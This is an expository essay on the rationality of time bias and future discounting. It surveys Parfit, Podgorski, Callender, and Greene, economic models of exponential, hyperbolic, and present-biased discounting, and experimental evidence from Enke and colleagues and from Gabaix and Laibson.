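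A second objection is that Proximus makes his own life worse. But people who sacrifice for their children or their art sometimes do too, and we don't usually think them irrational. Anyone who objects this way has to explain why it is irrational for Proximus to care about timing as well as his overall good. The best explanation seems to be that timing is arbitrary, so Podgorski concludes that the second objection adds little to the first.

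### Pains that are already over

Temporal neutrality also applies to the past, where many more people reject it. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. A nurse tells him that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in great pain, and then a drug to make him forget it, or he will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation. A temporally neutral person should hope for the one-hour operation, because their life would then contain nine fewer hours of pain.

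We care less about past pain than about future pain, even when we can't do anything about either. Suppose a prisoner knows that his guards will torture him this afternoon and that he can't prevent it. He still dreads the torture, and he will be relieved when it is over. So our inability to change the past doesn't explain why we care less about past pain.

*Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* reports that philosophers typically consider near bias irrational, while many accept future bias, the preference for pains to be past and pleasures to be future. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that this combination is untenable, and that anyone who rejects near bias should be completely time-neutral and so should not prefer the ten-hour operation.

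Parfit thinks we would be better off without a bias towards the future. He imagines a man called Timeless, who enjoys looking back on pleasures as much as looking forward to them. Timeless would mind growing old much less than we do, because he would have more to look back on as he had less to look forward to. But this doesn't show that the bias is irrational. Grief also makes people unhappy, but a person whose friend has died still has a reason to grieve.

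The hospital case doesn't show that Proximus's near bias is rational, because it may matter whether a pain is over even if it doesn't matter whether it comes next week or next year. But anyone who accepts this can no longer reject near bias on the ground that timing never matters, and needs a more specific objection.

### Whether we can criticise what people want

David Hume denied that reason can criticise a basic desire. On his view, a desire can be at fault if it depends on a false belief, as when you want to drink poison because you think it is water. But someone who knows all the facts and still prefers what he admits is the lesser good for himself isn't being unreasonable. If Hume is right, the first premise of the arbitrariness argument is false, and neither Proximus nor Garfield is irrational.

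One can reject that premise without going as far as Hume. The philosophers Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argued in 2011 that some considerations are neutral, giving no reason for or against a preference, and that it is permissible to act on them. Callender gives the example of choosing between opera tickets for this month and next month when everything else is the same. You have no reason to pick this month, but it would be odd to call you irrational for doing so. The example supports Proximus only to a limited extent, because he accepts a much worse pain so that it comes later, whereas you lose nothing by seeing the opera sooner.

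Garfield could also say that his desire gives him a reason. According to some theories of well-being, it is good for people to get what they want. If so, Garfield's wish to avoid pain on Mondays means that he loses more well-being from a Monday pain than from an equally intense Tuesday pain, so he isn't giving different weights to equal amounts of well-being. This seems circular, since his original preference couldn't have depended on a reason that the preference itself created. But Podgorski points out that Garfield might start with an arbitrary preference and later keep it for this better reason.

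The arbitrariness argument works only if all these views are wrong, and Podgorski notes that many philosophers hold at least one of them. He thinks the case against near bias is about as strong as the case against Garfield. We can either reject every theory that excuses Garfield, as Parfit did, or conclude that Garfield isn't irrational. Podgorski doesn't choose between these options, and he finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

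This disagreement bears on how economists use expected utility theory. Economists usually say they judge only whether preferences are consistent, not what people want. Yet many accept discounting the future at a constant rate and criticise discounting at a changing rate. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, thinks they are trying to express an older objection to all discounting without criticising anyone's desires. He argues that if we may never criticise what people want, we should accept every pattern of discounting. If we sometimes may, he thinks near bias is a good place to start, because a near-biased person prefers, for an arbitrary reason, a life that is worse by her own standards.

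The first part of Greene's argument seems right for someone who prefers (4, 5) to (10, 0) and always will. That person's preferences can be consistent, so anyone who calls them irrational is criticising what the person wants.

### Caring less about a changed self

Parfit defended a form of discounting in 1984 by arguing that my future is especially important to me partly because of how closely my mind then will be connected to my mind now. These connections include memories, intentions that I later carry out, and beliefs, desires and traits that I keep. Fewer of them survive over longer periods, so it can be rational for me to care less about my distant future. My concern falls because connections are lost, not because of the delay itself, so this is not strictly a pure time preference.

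Ahmed gives a numerical example of how this could work. Suppose that half of a woman's present mental states will still be connected to her mind in a year, and a tenth in five years. If her concern falls in proportion, she now values a unit of well-being in five years only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as much as a unit in one year.

He thinks this is the best justification for discounting, but argues that it supports only a kind that leads people to frustrate their own aims. The reason is that different connections fade at different speeds. In his deliberately extreme example, Alice loses half of her present memories and a fifth of her present character traits every day. If both matter equally, her concern for a day that is T days away is

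0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ

Well-being in two days is therefore worth about 68% as much to her as well-being tomorrow, but well-being in three days is worth about 72% as much as well-being in two days. The memories fade quickly, so her concern soon depends mainly on the traits, which last longer.

Suppose that on Monday someone offers Alice 100 units of well-being on Thursday in return for 70 on Wednesday. Both days are some way off, so she values the Thursday units at about 72 Wednesday units and accepts. On Tuesday, Wednesday is only a day away. If she still discounts in the same way, she now values the 100 Thursday units at only about 68 Wednesday units, so she trades them back for 69. The two trades leave her well-being on Thursday unchanged and reduce her well-being on Wednesday by one unit.

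Alice would avoid this loss if she had become more patient by Tuesday. Ahmed asks why the date should affect how much she cares about her future. But someone who thinks connections matter could answer that these connections may fade at different rates at different times in her life, so the date itself need not matter.

Podgorski's more basic objection is that a loss of connections may not be a good reason to care less about pain. We wouldn't think it acceptable to let a stranger suffer more because he doesn't share our beliefs, so it is unclear why a future self's different beliefs should make her suffering matter less. Connections also don't always weaken with time. If a hormonal illness will change a man's personality next week but wear off by the end of the month, he is now more closely connected to his self next month than to his self next week. On Parfit's view, he should care more about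 next month.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a view like Parfit's with an example. A woman of twenty has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years of happy life, but she would lose all her memories and have a completely different character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that she should take it, and thinks this is because she would be so weakly connected to the person who benefits. Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment. He also suggests that any reluctance might instead arise because the woman has projects to finish and people she loves, and can't do much for either if she forgets them.

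His own example avoids this complication. To save his life, Jekyll must have a painful operation and take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, or two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. If weak connections reduce the importance of his suffering by more than half, he should choose the two hours of pain. That choice seems clearly wrong. If McMahan's view can justify giving up sixty years for five, it should also justify the longer operation.

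Jekyll's case is good evidence that weak connections don't justify discounting pain, but it doesn't show that they never matter. Podgorski imagines that he will one day become devoted to competitive underwater hockey. He could reasonably feel that he has little reason to prepare now for an ambition that seems pointless to him, even though he cares whether he will be in pain at that age. People's projects change more than their wish to avoid suffering, so changes in the self support discounting future ambitions more than they support discounting future pleasure and pain.

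### Whether anyone has a pure time preference

The debate might have little practical relevance if nobody has a pure time preference, and Callender doubts that anyone does. When he was young, he never filled his car's tank because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. People likewise know that they will age and die, and that their tastes and abilities will change, so they have reasons other than pure time preference to care about when things happen.

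Callender admits that we can imagine separating time from these other factors. If everything in history had happened a year later, nothing would be better or worse for anyone, but that would only change the dates on the calendar. A real delay makes a person a year older, with a year less to live. To find a preference about time alone, we would have to imagine people who don't age or don't know that they will die, and it isn't clear why what is rational for them should matter to us. He suggests thinking about delay as we think about distance in space. People may not want to live near a rubbish dump because of the smell and the noise, and nobody tries to measure their pure preference for distance.

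Greene replies that the arbitrariness argument applies whenever nearness is one of a person's reasons, even if nobody has a pure time preference. Suppose a man prefers a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give him food poisoning. The second reason is bad, even if nobody has ever chosen a shop for that reason alone. Similarly, a woman may take one biscuit now instead of two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's may be stale and partly just because she gets to eat sooner. Someone who believes in temporal neutrality can accept the first reason and object to the second.

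To illustrate Greene's point, suppose each biscuit is worth one unit of well-being to her, and she thinks she has an 80% chance of getting and enjoying both tomorrow. Waiting has an expected value of 1.6 units, compared with 1 for taking one biscuit now, so uncertainty alone can't justify taking one now. If nothing else differs between the two days, that choice is justified only if getting a biscuit sooner matters in itself.

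Greene is right that a mixed preference can include a bad reason. But in real cases something else usually differs between the two days, and Callender's doubt makes it hard to say that any particular person is being irrational. Greene accepts that experiments haven't established whether nearness by itself affects people's preferences. He thinks it probably does, perhaps because sensitivity to nearness evolved as a quick way of judging how likely a reward was.

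### The order of good and bad periods

Many people would rather have a life that gets better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being. In 1983, Michael Slote compared two politicians. One spends his early career out of power and then achieves great things until he dies in office. The other succeeds when he is young and spends the rest of his life in obscurity. Slote thought the first man has the better life, even if their periods of success are equally good.

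He also argued that we take success in the prime of life more seriously than success in childhood. He accepted that this may be a preference for the goals people have at certain stages of life rather than a pure time preference. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, agrees that timing itself isn't what matters. She points out that if people reached their full powers between the ages of two and five, we might care most about what they achieved then.

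Slote went further and defended a preference for what comes later in life as such. Piper objects that if we judge a life from no particular moment, we cannot call one event later than another. That seems mistaken, because we can say whether one event came before another without saying which is past or future, as Callender's example of the assassinations of Lincoln and Kennedy shows. So Slote's preference makes sense, but it looks rather like Garfield's. It gives extra weight to a period because of where it falls in a life, which is arbitrary without some further reason.

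The philosopher Bradley Saad has argued for the opposite weighting. He starts from the theory that past events remain part of reality while future ones don't yet exist. On this theory, an early pleasure will have existed for longer than a late one, and he suggests that this makes it more valuable. Podgorski replies that a pleasure is better if someone feels it for longer, but not if it merely stays in the past for longer.

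A preference for improvement can be hard to distinguish from a preference for later well-being. Suppose a woman adds up her well-being in an earlier period, a, and a later period, b, and then adds a tenth of any improvement or subtracts a tenth of any decline:

a + b + 0.1(b − a) = 0.9a + 1.1b

A person who cares about the direction of her life can make the same choices as someone who weights its two periods by 0.9 and 1.1. Both value (10, 0) at 9 and (4, 5) at 9.1.

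Other preferences about direction do lead to different choices. Suppose a man minds only decline, so he adds up the well-being in both periods and subtracts a fifth of any fall. He values (10, 0) at 8 and (4, 5) at 9, so he also prefers the second life. But he is indifferent between (5, 9) and (6, 8), because both add up to 14 and neither gets worse. Someone who gives extra weight to the later period would prefer (5, 9).

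The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that it matters how the events of a life are related, not just when they happen. He compared two people who each spend ten years in an unhappy marriage and are then happily married for the rest of their lives. One divorces, marries someone else, and regards the first ten years as wasted. The other works through the difficulties with the same partner, and what they learn from the bad years makes the good ones possible. Their well-being might be the same in every year, but Velleman thought the second person has the better life, because the later years give the earlier ones a value they would not otherwise have.

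Podgorski distinguishes preferences like this from time bias. A woman who wants to have children only after she is married cares about the order of two events, but we wouldn't call her biased about time. Similarly, someone can want her efforts to lead to success without thinking that well-being matters more at sixty than at thirty. This seems right about Velleman's cases. But if a person would be just as pleased to get her late success by winning a lottery, its connection with her earlier efforts can't be her reason for preferring that it come late. She may like a life that improves, or she may be giving extra weight to its later years.

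If Velleman is right, it may be a mistake to ask how much weight each period deserves. Two lives could both have well-being of 4 in the first period and 5 in the second, and still differ in how good they are, because the later happiness resulted from the earlier difficulties in only one of them. No set of weights could capture that difference. Expected utility theory can still allow for it, since a person can assign the two lives different utilities even though both have the same well-being in each period.

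## Whether preferences that reverse over time are errors

People who give less weight to later well-being sometimes also change their minds about it, as Alice did when she made a trade on Monday and reversed it on Tuesday. Many economists who accept discounting itself would call this an error, because she undid her own plan without learning anything new.

### Constant and falling rates

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a simple formula for choices over time. A person judges a plan by adding up the utility of what she gets in each period, after multiplying it by a weight that shrinks with delay:

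V = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …

Here x₀ is what she gets now, x₁ is what she gets one period later, and δ is usually between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 per day, a unit of utility counts for 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after. Economists call this exponential discounting, and it means that each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

Robert Strotz showed in the mid-1950s why a constant rate matters. Today the person gives day 30 a weight of δ³⁰ and day 31 a weight of δ³¹, so day 31 counts δ times as much as day 30. When day 30 arrives, the weights are 1 and δ, so the ratio is the same. If she planned to wait for a larger reward on day 31, she will still want to wait. Her preferences are time consistent, meaning that when the time comes she still prefers what she earlier planned to choose, if she has learned nothing new. If the weights depend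 only on the length of the delay, only a constant rate guarantees this.

Many people seem to discount at a falling rate instead. A common model is hyperbolic discounting, for example

value = amount / (1 + 0.2 × days of delay)

Suppose a woman who follows this formula can have $100 on a certain day or $110 on the day after.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
|---|---|---|
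| 30 | $14.3 | $15.3 |
| 10 | $33.3 | $34.4 |
| 5 | $50.0 | $50.0 |
| 1 | $83.3 | $78.6 |
| 0 | $100.0 | $91.7 |

A month ahead she plans to wait for the $110, but in the last few days she switches to the $100. If a dealer let her swap one payment for the other, she would pay a little to get the $110 and later pay up to $8.33 to get the $100 back. An exponential discounter with a daily δ of 0.9 prefers the $100 both times, valuing the two payments at $100 and $99 on the day and at $4.24 and $4.20 a month ahead.

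Discounting at a constant rate does not make anyone prudent. A man with a daily discount factor of 0.5 would rather have $100 now than $199 tomorrow, and he might spend everything he owns in one weekend without departing from his plan. A hyperbolic discounter can be very patient if her rate starts low. Samuelson, who proposed the constant-rate formula, denied that it had any bearing on welfare. Callender recounts that economists came to treat it as a standard of rationality after Strotz's result.

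### New information and changed circumstances

Most experiments ask people on a single day to choose between payments at different dates. Many participants prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, points out that these people haven't reversed any preference. If they still want to wait for the $120 when the year is up, they will have kept to their plan.

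In 2015 the economist Yoram Halevy separated three conditions that are easy to run together:

- Stationarity: on any one day, a person ranks two rewards the same way if we postpone both by the same amount.
- Time consistency: she ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way whichever day we ask her.
- Invariance: she ranks two rewards the same way if we postpone both of them, and the day on which we ask, by the same amount.

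Any two of stationarity, time consistency and invariance imply the third. Someone who violates stationarity must therefore also violate time consistency or invariance, and an experiment held on one day can't show which. To predict that she will reverse her preference, we have to assume that in a year she will feel the same about waiting a week as she does now.

A person may have a good reason to choose differently when the same payments are further away. Suppose a woman can collect $100 from a shop today or $110 tomorrow. She thinks there is an even chance that the shop is sound and will never close, and otherwise it has a 20% chance of closing each day. The shop has a 90% chance of being open tomorrow, so the $110 is worth $99 to her and she takes the $100. If the choice is a month away, the shop has about a 50% chance of still being open on either day. The $110 is then worth about $55 and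 the $100 about $50, so she plans to wait. If the shop is still open when the day comes, she can be nearly certain that it is sound, and she waits as planned. She discounts at a falling rate, but she never changes her mind and has no pure time preference. Callender cites several studies, including one by Peter Sozou in 1998, on how uncertain dangers can make hyperbolic discounting sensible.

New circumstances can also give people a reason to abandon a plan. Wendy Janssens and two co-authors asked people in rural Nigeria to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, then asked them again at a later date. According to Callender, 43.4% of participants changed their ranking, but only about half of these had also broken stationarity. The others tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income. A farmer who planned to wait for the larger sum and then lost her crop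 has good reason to take the smaller one at once, though her choices alone would make her look inconsistent.

The same difficulty affects the experiments in which children could have a small treat now or a larger one if they waited for the experimenter to return. Nobody told the children how long the wait would be. A child who waits ten minutes and then gives up may have weak self-control, or she may have reasonably concluded from the long absence that the experimenter won't be back soon.

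### The case for a constant rate

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender builds the best argument he can for exponential discounting and then rejects it. The argument starts from time consistency and invariance, which together imply stationarity. Stationarity leads to a constant discount rate if the person also satisfies some standard axioms. Someone whose preferences are not time consistent risks losing money to a dealer, and someone whose preferences are not invariant seems to care about calendar dates for no reason.

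His 2023 paper derives both conditions from temporal neutrality, which he divides into two claims. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future. This leads to time consistency, because the two rankings differ only in which day counts as today. The second is that an event's calendar date shouldn't matter, which leads to invariance.

People care about dates such as anniversaries, which seems to conflict with invariance. The philosopher Katie Steele replied to Callender that economists can include such reasons in the description of the outcome, by treating birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne. Callender likes this reply. It makes invariance a rule about how to describe outcomes, which leaves time consistency as the main substantive premise. The rule needs limits, because no choice would ever count as a reversal if an investigator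 could also treat "$100 without having to wait" as a special good that exists only on the day itself.

One of Callender's two main doubts about time consistency is that, as with other money pumps, few people will ever meet a dealer who knows enough to exploit them. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer version of the 2023 argument, compares someone who discounts by 5% in every period with someone who discounts by 4.99% in one period and 5% in all the others. It is hard to imagine a dealer who could profit from the difference.

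The other doubt is that people change. A man who says he has just bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago seems odd rather than rational. Callender therefore thinks a constant discount rate is the right standard only when the person and her circumstances stay much the same. His example is someone who sets an alarm at night to get up for work. Eight hours later, she has changed little and still wants her income.

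Callender is right that experiments held on one day don't show people to be irrational, and that discounting at a falling rate can be sensible over a lifetime. But people who complain about their own reversals often have in mind alarms, diets and last drinks, where little changes in a few hours except how near the temptation is. His objections do little to excuse a woman who resolves every evening to get up at six and turns off the alarm every morning.

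Temporal neutrality is also a doubtful foundation for a constant discount rate. Time consistency and invariance both allow the length of the wait between two rewards to matter, so someone who satisfies them may still discount steeply. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also states a stricter condition, which rules out discounting altogether. Under it, a person who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it would arrive in a hundred years and the blue one today. If timing is an arbitrary reason for a preference, as Sidgwick and Rawls thought, the natural conclusion is that δ should be 1, not merely constant. Anyone who allows people to discount at a constant rate therefore needs a different objection to reversals. The most convincing is the practical objection that a person who can't rely on herself to carry out a plan has less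 reason to make one.

### Discounting without impatience

A reversal may also come from poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a person who cares equally about all times but has to estimate how good future events will be. She imagines each event, and the further away it is, the less accurate her impression. Like someone with an imprecise impression of a sum of money, she should allow for error by moving her estimate towards what is usual for events of that kind:

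estimate = μ + (s − μ) / (1 + αt)

Here μ is the average value of such events, s is how good this one seems when she imagines it, and t is how far away it is. The formula assumes that the variance of her errors grows in proportion to the delay. The number α is the variance that each period of delay adds, divided by the variance of the events' true values.

If μ is zero, her average estimate is the true value divided by 1 + αt, which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With an α of 0.2 per day, she values rewards on average as the woman in the table does, so her preferences tend to reverse too. But her reversals come from seeing the rewards more clearly as they approach.

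Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would lower her utility by 2 units, and hitting the pothole would lower it by 4. Most potholes lower it by only 1, and at this distance her impression deserves a weight of a tenth. On average she will estimate the damage at 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, so she drives on and regrets it. She wouldn't have wanted anyone to lock the steering wheel in advance, because she made the mistake through poor visibility, not weak will.

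Whether a choice is improvable, in Bernheim and colleagues' sense, depends on where the error comes from. If a driver could not have seen how deep a pothole was, a perfect reasoner with the same information would have driven on too. But if a student knows all the relevant facts but chooses a course without properly imagining the career it leads to, he could have chosen better by thinking harder.

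The model makes some predictions that a taste for earlier rewards does not. Delay should make a below-average event look better. If trips are usually worth 1 and the next one will be worth 0.5, the estimate of its value averages 0.75 when it is ten days away and α is 0.1 per day. People should also seem more patient about things they understand well. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled looking for food. A fixed taste for earlier rewards could not explain the difference, though the monkeys may have misunderstood the abstract task.

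Gabaix and Laibson say that discounting caused by poor foresight exists alongside ordinary discounting and a special attraction to the present. Familiar temptations support this view. Someone who has turned off the same alarm a hundred times knows how the bed will feel and how rushed she will be afterwards. If her only problem were forecasting, experience should have corrected it. The model also explains less about choices involving stated sums of money, since there is little to forecast about an extra $10 tomorrow.

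### Complexity and delay

People may know exactly what they will receive and when, and still find it hard to combine the amount and the delay into one value. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this with the mirror method Oprea had used for lotteries. Participants valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. In the mirror version, they valued an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. That payment is worth $30.64 to anyone who prefers more money to less, however impatient they are.

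The 500 participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. They treated delayed payments similarly. For example, someone who values $50 in a year at $35 and $50 in seven years at $20 discounts by 30% a year over the short delay but only about 12% a year over the long one. On average, the annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, the equivalent rate fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra reductions, 86% as much.

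Participants are less likely to have confused the two kinds of problem here than in the lottery experiments, where they may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries. Enke and colleagues compared only valuations from whichever kind of problem each person saw first, so the people valuing mirrors had not yet seen any delayed payments. Individuals' valuations in the two kinds of problem had a correlation of 0.34. A remaining difficulty is that the mirrors require repeated multiplication, whereas someone thinking about a real delay might just ask herself how much she minds waiting.

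Two further tests don't depend on mirrors. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people to value delayed payments, say how sure they were of each answer, and repeat some of the problems. People changed their answers in 60% of the repeated problems. Between delays of about one month and seven years, the annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in unsure answers but only by a factor of 2 in confident ones. Confidence can be a poor guide to error in choices about risk, but comparing inconsistent answers with consistent ones showed much the same pattern. When answers were both confident and consistent, the rate fell only about a tenth as much as in the rest. These payments were hypothetical, but similar patterns appeared among 500 people who chose between real food delivery vouchers.

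In the other test, they made the problems harder by writing the amounts of money or the dates as arithmetic expressions and giving people 25 seconds to answer. The annual discount rate then fell even more steeply with delay. In related work, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their choices between earlier and later payments were more likely to follow expert advice, which suggests that they did not see those choices as expressing a settled taste.

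This is good evidence that people adjust too little for the length of a delay, and that much of the apparent fall in their discount rates comes from this error. That error doesn't explain the reversal in the table, where the wait is one day in every row and only its distance from the present changes. Enke and colleagues tested the effect of distance separately by postponing both payments by four to six months. This lowered the annual rate by about 3 to 4 percentage points with real or hypothetical delays, but the matching change in the mirrors raised it by 3.8 points. The effect was no stronger in people who were unsure of their answers. So some attraction to the present remains even when the problem is easy enough for people to feel certain.

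### How strong present bias is

Economists often measure this attraction by adding a number β to Samuelson's formula. The weights on successive periods become 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, and a person with a β below 1 is present-biased. If her β is 0.85 and δ is almost 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $93.50 to her now, so she takes $100 today. If both payments are moved back a month, β reduces both equally and she prefers the $110. With a β of 0.95 she would wait in both cases, because she would reverse her preference only if the later payment were less than about 5% larger than the earlier one.

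Estimates of β for money depend heavily on the method. In the mirrors, where there was no delay and the true β was 1, the usual fitting method gave 0.85. For delayed payments it gave 0.87 in confident answers and 0.72 in unsure ones. Enke and colleagues note that experiments in which people divide a budget between dates often find a β close to 1, citing a 2021 review by Taisuke Imai and co-authors. Present bias for money therefore seems weaker than many earlier estimates implied, and most people would reverse only when they already nearly preferred the other option.

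Money is an imperfect test of impatience, because someone who takes $100 today can spend it next month. Some economists therefore study unpleasant work, which people can't save or borrow. Even with work, impatience depends partly on how long people think. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Alex Imas and two co-authors in which people divided a task between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to think chose more patiently than those who decided at once.

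### Competing selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers a different account of reversals, in which a person resembles a series of selves who bargain with one another. Each self discounts hyperbolically and can upset the plans of the others. In the table, the self a month ahead wants the $110 and the self on the day wants the $100. They disagree because they are at different distances in time from the rewards, not because either has made a bad forecast or an arithmetic mistake.

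On this account, people who foresee the conflict should try to bind their later selves, for instance by putting the alarm clock across the room. Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster would not do this, because she expects her later self to know better. Gabaix and Laibson argue that real markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that in experiments people will pay little or nothing to restrict their own choices. This is some evidence for their model, but people who don't foresee their reversals wouldn't pay for commitment either. Ainslie's selves also have less need to pay for it, because they can adopt a rule and treat each choice as a precedent.

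Suppose the woman in the table faces the same choice every ten days and believes that whatever she does today she will do every time. Waiting today loses her $8.33 in present value. Waiting on each later occasion gains her about $1 or less, because those choices are still far off. If the series has at least 14 choices, counting today's, the gains outweigh the loss and she prefers to wait every time. Adopting one rule for the whole series would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because he ranks the two payments the same way each time.

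If none of a person's selves at different times is mistaken, it is unclear whose preference should decide whether a reversal is an error. One option is to go by what the person wants to want. For example, someone who enjoys chocolate ice cream might rather be the kind of person who prefers coffee. Callender reports an objection by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who asks why these higher-order preferences should always take priority, since people sometimes revise them after learning from their lower-order ones.

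Ainslie's rule suggests a way to criticise some reversals without favouring one self over another. Even on the day, when the $100 tempts her most, the woman would rather wait every time than give in every time. She would most like to give in today and wait on every later occasion, but if she has broken that resolution before, she has little reason to think she will keep it now.
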